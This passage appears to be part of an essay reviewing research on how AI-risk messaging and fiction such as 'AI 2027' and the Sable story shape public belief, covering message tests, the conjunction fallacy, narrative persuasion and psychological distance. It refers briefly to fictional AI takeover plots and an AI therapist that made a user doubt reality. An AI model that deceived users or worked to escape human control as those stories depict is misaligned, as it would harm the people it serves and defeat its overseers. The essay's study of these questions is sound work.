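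Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the abstract it came last in every group.

This kind of test compares messages only with one another, so the ranking doesn't show how many of the 18 messages, if any, would move people to act. Nobody in the study signed a petition or wrote to a politician. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore be less useful to a campaign than it looks.

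Three messages are also a very small sample of a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that line, people would have picked the theme as best and worst about equally often. A different sentence about extinction might have changed that theme's score too. The messages were also single sentences rather than stories.

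Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that affect their own lives. The researchers expect the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to make most readers defensive, and *AI 2027* to feel unrealistic to people who can't picture growth that fast. They admit they have no experiments showing that any of this happens with AI.

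Their argument also has an awkward exception in *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they themselves cite as having moved the public. They reply that nuclear war was less abstract in 1983 because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the obstacle is unfamiliarity rather than extinction itself, and a danger can become familiar. In focus groups run by the research firm Engagious in 2026, a real AI incident made catastrophe much easier to believe (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

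A British trial gives better evidence about what moves people to act. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, planned it partly because it could find almost no research on how to mobilise people about AI, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the results. The trial had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but that figure covers everyone, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

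Extinction came last in both countries, although the top theme in America did only moderately well in Britain. The Forum post reports the same pattern outside surveys. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison isn't fair, because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march in London.

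But a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that people rated "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons not to develop advanced AI (*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*). The results are compatible, since someone can think extinction is an excellent reason for caution and still do nothing about it. The evidence is fairly good that a sentence about extinction is a weak way to begin a mass campaign, but it is much less informative about longer works or about officials. The Forum post itself notes that a three-person team used extinction risk to win public support from over a hundred British parliamentarians.

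### Do present harms lose out?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk aren't constructive, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes their view. Their argument assumes that people have a limited amount of concern, so those who worry more about extinction will worry less about discrimination or fake videos.

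Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

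Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The catastrophic headlines raised belief that AI could cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised belief that AI could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could easily be chance.

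One result looked like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for the likelihood that some would appear to be supported by chance. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They then ran the larger third experiment, in which the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to be meaningful. People in that experiment still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

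*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her wording fits the data better, because five headlines in one survey can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test stories, which other researchers have studied separately.

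They also measured what individuals think, but many critics worry more about institutions. A minister may care equally about biased algorithms and extinction and still have time for only one bill this year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms. The review treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

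The institutional version is right only if talk of extinction changes what institutions do and draws their attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts both steps. Critics say such talk attracts hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. The paper takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from present harms when they push for self-regulation, though it questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent. Nobody seems to have studied ministries and foundations the way Hoes and Gilardi studied the public, so the claim about institutions remains possible but unproved.

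### Saying what one believes

People who believe that AI could kill everyone can reply that the message tests measure what the public responds to, not whether the danger is real. If they talk only about jobs, they mislead their supporters about what they want, and they may get a policy that does nothing about the danger. They would be like an engineer who thinks a bridge may collapse but campaigns about potholes because a survey found that drivers care more about them. The campaign would be more popular, and the council might well fill the potholes, but the bridge would be no safer.

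Trippenbach and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that anger about chatbots that harm children could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. But they concede that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots. The Forum post is only about what to mention first, and doesn't call for anyone to stop working on catastrophic risk. A campaigner can begin with jobs and discuss extinction openly in the next paragraph, which would be dishonest only if they left extinction out altogether.

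The duty to describe a danger truthfully is a good reason to write about extinction, but it doesn't excuse misleading imagery. A writer who thinks people may lose control through a long series of sensible business decisions gives a false picture by inventing one brilliant machine that plans it all. The complaint about familiar fiction therefore holds up better than the other two, even though much of the evidence for it comes from workshops and interviews. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect something like Sable, so for them the villain is part of an honest description, but readers will need other stories to learn what else could happen.

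## Whether vivid detail distorts judgements of probability

A writer can believe every word of a story about losing control of AI and still give readers a poor idea of how likely it is. This was part of Marcus's complaint about *AI 2027*, and it rests on the rule that two events can't both happen more often than either one happens (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). If it rains on 30 percent of days, it can't be both rainy and windy on more than 30 percent of them. The rule holds whether or not the events are connected, so each detail a writer adds to a story lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

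Readers often judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of the events alone, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports the classic experiments on it. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

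### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. Participants judged the combination more than three times as likely, even though it is only one of the ways the suspension could happen.

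Students made the same mistake when they estimated the chance of a flood that would drown more than a thousand people. They gave a 2.2 percent chance to such a flood somewhere in North America, but 3.1 percent to one caused by an earthquake in California.

In both cases, the extra detail is a cause. People can easily see that an invasion of Poland would probably lead to a diplomatic crisis, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the high chance of a crisis *given* an invasion raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. In another experiment that supports this, they asked students whether a man picked at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58 percent wrongly chose the second. When the heart attack and the age belonged to different men, so that the age could not explain the heart attack, only 29 percent made the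 same error.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more probable. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. Only 23 percent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. Among students whose list said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50 percent did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it is reasonable and fairly likely but doesn't come to mind at once. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 because DeepCent is two months behind. That reason makes the vote easier to believe, but a vote to continue for that particular reason can't be more probable than a vote to continue for any reason.

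One objection to the Istanbul result is that no forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Reading about Poland also reminded forecasters of a plausible way for relations to break down. Perhaps the others failed to think of one, in which case their average of 0.14 percent was too low. The experiment can't settle this, because it shows only that the two averages are inconsistent. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky argues that the word "and" should have alarmed the forecasters and led them to cut their estimates by a factor of at least four, but he adds that thinking about why the countries would break off relations might also have helped them. Applying his rule would greatly lower the estimated probability of the Sable story, which he and Soares accept, but a reader absorbed in the plot is less likely to multiply the probabilities of its details.

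Another objection is that people may not use the word "probable" as mathematicians do. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a bet that didn't mention probability. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in a series of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red-green-red-red-red. Another added a green at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Yet 65 percent chose the longer one, apparently because its larger share of green better matched the die.

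The researchers acknowledge that they designed their problems to elicit the error, so the percentages don't show how common it is in ordinary life. The problems were also only a sentence or two long, so applying the results to a story the length of *AI 2027* involves guesswork.

AI researchers gave a similar pattern of answers about extinction. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for the probability that this would happen through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 10 percent, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen. AI Impacts thought the difference could be noise, since different people answered the two questions and there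 were only about 150 in each group, or the same error people make about Linda.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), whose results first appeared in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), put the questions to a much larger group in 2023. In answer to the general question, 47 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 51 percent did so for the question about losing control, a difference small enough to be chance. A third version added "within the next 100 years" to the general question, and the figure fell to 41 percent. A deadline narrows the question without suggesting how the disaster would come about, and the answers went down, as they should. These results fit the pattern of the earlier experiments but are weak evidence for it.

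### Ten steps and ten routes

Suppose a story about AI needs ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. A reader who considers them one at a time will find every step believable, but the chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. As with Marcus's eight developments, the result depends heavily on the figure for each step. At 90 percent a step, the story has a 35 percent chance, and at 70 percent it has less than 3.

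Suppose there are ten independent routes to losing control, each with a 5 percent chance. A reader who considers them one at a time will correctly judge each one unlikely. But the chance that none of them happens is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one does.

Both calculations assume that the events are independent, and in the case of AI they almost certainly aren't. The first is easy to fix, because the answer is still 11 percent if each 80 percent is the chance of a step *given* that all the earlier ones have happened. The second is harder, because the routes may have causes in common. For example, a reliable way to read an AI's goals might block most of them at once. The total risk would be 5 percent if the ten routes could only happen together, and 50 percent if no two of them could happen in the same future.

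One improbable story therefore neither proves nor refutes the general risk. The dispute is about how many routes there are and how likely each one is. A critic could accept all ten routes, give each a probability of half a percent, and get a total of about 5 percent.

People tend to get both kinds of sum wrong, in opposite directions. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A reader may therefore overestimate the ten-step story's 11 percent probability and underestimate the ten-route risk's 40 percent. It is hard to say whether fiction has left people too worried about AI or not worried enough, because they may overrate the story they read and underrate the risk it is supposed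 to illustrate.

### Why the likeliest history is too fast

A story with dates has a further problem. Suppose a project has five stages, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of a two-year delay. There are 32 possible histories, depending on which stages are delayed.

| Number of delays | How late the project is | Histories of this kind | Chance of each one | Chance of this many delays |
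|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On time | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 2 years | 5 | 7.2% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 4 years | 10 | 3.1% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 6 years | 10 | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 8 years | 5 | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The most likely single history is the one with no delays. It has a 17 percent chance, more than twice that of any other, but the project still finishes late 83 percent of the time. Across all histories, the median delay is two years and the average is three. A writer who asks at each of the five stages what will most probably happen next will correctly answer "no delay" every time, and so will produce the 17 percent history.

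In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, writing for himself and not for the institute, called the *AI 2027* scenario unrealistically smooth, though he admired it and broadly shared its fears. He thought the team's method of working forward led to the planning fallacy, the habit of planning as though nothing will go wrong. In the real world, he wrote, a president puts tariffs on chips, a superpower attacks its neighbour, or an important chief executive turns out to be a criminal. Adding a couple of such events would have made the story more realistic in its weirdness but less likely to come true, because those particular events probably wouldn't happen.

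Harms therefore accepted that in the most likely single narrative, people lose control at the end of 2027, but he put the median date around 2030 or 2031. He expected readers to judge the scenario too fast in hindsight because it had left out some unlikely event that then happened, and he wished the team had warned them of this more visibly. A fair assessment of the dates in *AI 2027* has to consider the full range its writers gave as well as the year in the title.

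The table includes only delays. If shortcuts were as common as delays and saved as much time, the smooth history would fall in the middle of the range and wouldn't be too fast. Harms argued that some surprises, such as a breakthrough in hardware, speed things up, but by less than a war or strict regulation can slow them down. That is probably true of bike sheds but less certain for AI, where the central question is whether automated research will produce much bigger shortcuts than people are used to.

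### Imagining an outcome

A story may change a reader's estimate of how likely an event is even if it contains no new information. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the American presidential election of 1976, which was about to take place. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the exercise did not affect how many wins they predicted.

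Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, but this had no additional effect. He concluded that an event seems more likely when it comes to mind easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If the same is true of AI scenarios, the footnotes and supporting forecasts in *AI 2027* may affect a reader's sense of the odds less than picturing the committee voting does. Imagining an event also makes it seem more likely whether or not it will happen. Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory were closer to the truth, but only because the experimenter had happened to assign them the winner.

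Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They also found that homeowners who imagined themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when offered it.

People also misjudge dangers they hear about in daily life. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often various causes kill. Respondents overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and they judged some causes to be more frequent than others that kill just as many people. We can find these mistakes by checking death statistics, but no such statistics exist for AI takeovers.

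One small experiment tested a scenario about AI. In 2025 a researcher who studies AI arms races recruited 42 people from the Telegram channel of an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half first read a scenario in which they were the American president during a crisis. China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China would soon put the AI in control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Of these readers, 38 percent authorised the strike. All the participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries in the next hundred years.

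| Form of cooperation | Without the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher in the group that had read the crisis. The combined p-value was 0.04, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about once in 25 experiments if the crisis had no effect. With only about twenty people in each group, all from one unusual community, the result justifies little more than running a bigger experiment. The participants also did more than read a story, since they had to decide whether to start a war. The result is interesting because none of the four agreements appears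 in the crisis. Imagining a disaster seems to have made ways of preventing it look more likely, whereas Carroll's students raised their estimates only of what they had imagined. Nobody knows whether the higher or the lower estimates are closer to the truth.

### Spelling out the possibilities

In the examples so far, extra detail has mostly misled people, but it can also correct an error. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the cases a description covers, which psychologists call unpacking, raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. For example, "death from heart disease, cancer or any other natural cause" seems more likely than "death from a natural cause", although they mean the same thing.

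Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors judged a group of illnesses more likely when more of them were named. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors estimated the chances of two named illnesses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50 percent. The other half saw a list that also named three of the illnesses covered by "none of the above". They put those three and the rest of that category at 69 percent in total. Their estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group. The longer list had apparently reminded the doctors of illnesses they had overlooked, or had made them take those illnesses more seriously.

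In a second experiment, unpacking made the estimates worse. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 doctors in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year, living for one to ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the four averages should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 164. Each group overestimated its own outcome compared with published figures, probably because it was the only outcome they were asked about. When medical students were given just two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or dying there, the averages added up to 99 percent.

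The effect also appears when people know that the outcome they are asked about was chosen at random, for instance when they estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of their own phone number. So taking the question as a hint that the outcome was likely probably doesn't fully explain the doctors' answers. Support theory doesn't fit every experiment, though. It predicts that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite will add up to 100 percent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100 percent in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

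The theory gives some support to both defenders and critics of AI scenarios. "People lose control of AI" is a packed description, and someone who can't think of a way it could happen is likely to rate its probability too low, as the Stanford doctors did with the illnesses they had forgotten. A few different scenarios would help that person. But a reader who finishes the Sable story has read many pages about one outcome and no description of the alternatives, which is closer to the position of the Tel Aviv doctors. *AI 2027* is better because it has two endings, but both include superintelligence by 2028. The futures in which AI progress stalls, or continues for decades without a crisis, remain packed.

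Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. Their advice is a better reason to want rival scenarios than Kokotajlo's usual one, which is that critics owe him an equal effort. Even if nobody disputed anything in *AI 2027*, its readers would judge the odds better after reading an equally detailed account of an uneventful 2027. The five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, which include an AI winter, come close to providing this.

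### When detail helps

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and set bounds on its probability, but that using them as the main way to estimate that probability could be "highly misleading". By the conjunction rule, a scenario sets a lower bound on the probability of its outcome. A reader who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that events will follow the plot of *AI 2027* to a loss of control must give loss of control in general at least a 2 percent chance. The story doesn't set an upper bound, because control could also be lost in other ways.

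Detail is most useful to someone who thinks an outcome is impossible or has forgotten some of the ways it could happen. It does the most harm to someone who already has a single story in mind and judges how likely it is by how easy it is to follow. Explaining the motives and causes more fully then makes the estimate worse, because the story becomes more coherent while more specific things have to happen for it to come true.

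Small changes to the question reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for the second question. The error rate fell to 31 percent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25 percent when the question was about a hundred individual men instead of percentages. With both changes, it was 11 percent. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly picture a hundred possible futures and ask how many have companies automating AI research by 2030, how many of those also have people losing control, and how many of those have it happening through a committee vote and a treaty between two machines. Each number can be no larger than the one before it.

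This makes the answers consistent, but not necessarily correct. College graduates in one survey gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the researchers asked differently and gave examples of the odds of other rare events, the answers were nearly a million times lower. Grace and colleagues cite this gap as an extreme case of how much wording matters. Neither version of the question contained a story, so removing fiction from the debate would still leave most people without a reliable sense of the odds.

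## Whether stories change what the public believes

The Linda problem and others like it are only a few sentences long, but persuasion researchers have also tested complete short stories, radio serials and feature films, usually to find out whether people agree with a story's message more after taking it in. They generally do, by a modest amount. But hardly any of this research concerns AI, and nobody appears to have published a randomised test comparing the beliefs of people given *AI 2027* or the Sable story with those of people given something else. Any conclusion about how the two works affect the public has to come from experiments on other stories and on other kinds of writing about AI.

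### Getting lost in a story

Psychologists call a reader's absorption in a story *narrative transportation*. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) describe it as a state in which attention, imagination and feeling all focus on the story's events. They compare the reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and returns slightly changed. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may also fail to think of facts that contradict the plot.

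A story may persuade in a way that an argument can't. People can check an argument against what they already know, but Green and Brock suggest that readers absorbed in a story are less able to do this, and less willing because they would have to stop reading to object. A vivid story may also feel a bit like first-hand experience, and readers may pick up beliefs from characters they like.

Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 statements that readers rated on a seven-point scale, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." In most of their experiments, people read "Murder at the Mall", a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The more absorbed they were, the more their beliefs afterwards agreed with the story, and the fewer false notes they found in it. But people who already agreed with the story may have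 been more easily absorbed by it. To test whether absorption itself changes beliefs, Green and Brock ran a final experiment with 258 people, in which they gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed. Those readers agreed with the story less.

Telling readers that a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people can disbelieve a story and still learn from it. But labeling a story fiction isn't quite the same as stating that its events won't happen, and this story involved a murder, which readers already knew was possible.

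Some texts and situations absorb people more than others, as Green and Appel (2024) describe in a later review. *AI 2027* probably absorbs readers less than the Sable story does, because its footnotes, charts and boxes keep interrupting the plot. These interruptions may make it less persuasive as fiction, but they give readers more chances to object.

### How far stories move people

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, based on 7,376 people. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though they had only five results on behaviour. In an experiment where half the people read a story, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 65 percent of the readers end up agreeing with the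 story more than the average non-reader does, compared with 50 percent if the story had no effect.

A newer analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), covers only film, television and radio. It includes 77 experiments with more than 24,000 people. Compared with people who saw nothing or something unrelated, audiences moved towards the story's message by 0.28 standard deviations in attitudes, 0.32 in beliefs and 0.21 in behaviour. Stories made mainly to entertain persuaded people about as well as stories made to teach. But the effects were larger in laboratories and online than in ordinary life, so an online survey about an AI story would probably exaggerate its effect.

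Rahmani and colleagues also looked at 14 experiments that compared a story with a plain message containing the same information. The stories were slightly more persuasive on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If being absorbed in a story stopped people from objecting, the stories should have been clearly more persuasive. Critics who say that stories persuade without giving reasons may therefore overestimate how much fiction adds to a message's persuasiveness. They could still be right that stories don't give reasons, because a story can change as many minds as a plain message without giving good grounds for its conclusion.

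Written stories, such as *AI 2027* and the Sable story, may be less persuasive than films. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a much smaller overall correlation of 0.063, and the effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. However, in *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a recent experiment on foreign policy, an AI-generated video changed people's preferences no more than a long written version did, and both changed them more than the few sentences that such experiments normally use. Length may matter more than the medium, in which case experiments with very short texts would underestimate the effect of a whole chapter.

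### What remained after a month

Climate fiction is closer to AI risk scenarios than a story about a murder in a shopping centre is, because it also uses invented events to warn about a danger that lies mostly in the future. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on its effects. Some participants read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future of permanent drought. Others read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realistic story about people avoiding the subject of climate change in the present. A control group read a short story by David Foster Wallace. The researchers chose Americans who were already "concerned" or "cautious" about global warming, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*, so the results don't show how the stories would affect people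 who dismiss the problem.

Immediately afterwards, readers of either climate story were more worried about climate change than the control group, gave it a higher priority, and expected more droughts, poverty and refugees. The effects were mostly small, and about the same for both stories. When the researchers questioned the same people a month later, the effects had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant.

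Schneider-Mayerson, in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, argues that the experiment gives a lower limit on fiction's effect. He points out that most people read novels rather than single short stories, and meet the same message again in films, journalism and music. Rahmani and colleagues offer him some support, because in the experiments they pooled, effects measured after a delay were about as large as immediate ones. Some of those experiments used television series and radio dramas, which can repeat a message many times. Readers of *AI 2027* have also had plenty of reminders, because AI has been in the news almost constantly since the scenario was published. But these reminders make it harder to tell how much of readers' current concern comes from the story.

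A story can also influence mainly people who are already concerned, or lead them to make only small changes in behaviour. In an earlier survey of 161 readers of climate novels, Schneider-Mayerson found that they were younger, more liberal and more concerned about the climate than people who didn't read such books. The back cover usually reveals the subject, so sceptics don't pick the books up. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably alerts sceptics in the same way. A Texas teacher who read Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* wrote that it had made her reconsider her values and priorities, and that she had begun using recyclable shopping bags.

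Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife* had a more worrying effect on some readers. He wanted readers to sympathise with climate refugees, and many did. But a cashier in Pennsylvania who described himself as very liberal thought about what people without clean water might do to him to get his, and wrote, "That thought frightens me." *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, although they didn't reduce trust in politics. Nobody has tested whether stories about AI do the same, which matters for anyone writing about a company that brings about human extinction.

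### Killer robots

In a study published in 2018, political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinion about real machines. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and television series they had seen from a list. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents complain that the phrase frightens people with images from films.

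The phrase had no effect, Young and Carpenter write in an article for Good Authority. Half the participants answered the questions about films first, which should have made them think of robots, but this also made no significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just answered the film questions.

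The order of the questions was random, but participants had chosen how much science fiction they watched, and those who watch a great deal may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The results therefore give little support to the idea that the *Terminator* films made the public afraid of AI. They don't rule out a slow effect on a whole society, because almost everyone in the survey had grown up with the same films, and an experiment can't compare them with people who hadn't.

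### Bringing a danger closer

*Psychological distance* is how remote a risk feels in time, place, likelihood or personal relevance. Losing control of AI can seem remote in all four ways. The dates in *AI 2027* bring it closer in time, but an experiment on jobs suggests that a near date has little effect by itself.

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, while others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. Overall, people who read a date were slightly more worried about losing their jobs than the control group, but their support for retraining or a basic income didn't noticeably change, according to UC Merced's announcement, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Individually, only the 2060 date raised worry significantly, perhaps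 because people found it easier to believe. The announcement also says that shorter timelines made people more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tried to reduce distance more personally by having people write, with help from AI, about a danger in their own lives. Their program asks each participant about their circumstances and uses the answers to write the opening of a story about them, predict how the event would affect them, and plan a plot. The participant then continues the story, and the program suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In early tests, people would type "I was" and the AI would supply an emotion they didn't feel. They disliked this, so the researchers told the AI to leave thoughts and feelings to the writer. In the two later experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496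 suggestions.

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. Another read a professionally written story about a girl who recovers from cancer thanks to a new immunotherapy. A third used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second experiment split 894 people into groups in the same way but was about a cyberattack on satellites, and the reading group got a scenario from a NATO workshop.

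The researchers then asked people how close the issue felt (for example, how clearly they could imagine funding cuts affecting them personally) and what the government should do. The table gives, in standard deviations, the advantage of writing about one's own life.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
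| How close the risk felt | Writing about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Writing about something unrelated | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Writing made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed people's policy views much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because more people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and people's political ideology predicted their views on it better. In the science experiment, writing shifted the views of people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading a story, but hardly shifted the views of people who knew more. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because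 the researchers also increased the number of policy questions from two to seven between the experiments, and two may have been too few to detect a change.

AI risk could resemble either of the two subjects. AI receives far more attention than satellite security, so many people will already have opinions about it. But the particular way of losing control that a scenario describes may be as new to them as a day without satellites was to these participants. Several said they hadn't realised how many ordinary things, such as card payments, depend on satellites. A story about a supermarket that can no longer run without its AI might have the same effect.

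Feeling close to the issue seems to have mattered more than absorption in the story. In a statistical model of both experiments, most of the effect on attitudes that the researchers could trace went through closeness alone, some went through closeness and then absorption, and none went through absorption alone. The model can't prove that closeness was the cause, because the researchers measured everything at the same time. Closeness and absorption also overlap, since one statement on Green and Brock's scale for absorption is "The events in the narrative are relevant to my everyday life."

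If the finding holds for AI, both *AI 2027* and the Sable story are at a disadvantage, because they take place largely in data centres, company offices and the White House, where few readers can picture themselves. This would fit the guess by Trippenbach and colleagues that messages about extinction do badly partly because people can't connect them with their own lives.

Personal stories have their own problems. Some participants became so interested in their own medical troubles that they forgot about science funding in general. Others complained that the story showed their day going wrong but never explained how better cybersecurity would have prevented it. One person's AI suggested calling an aunt who had died.

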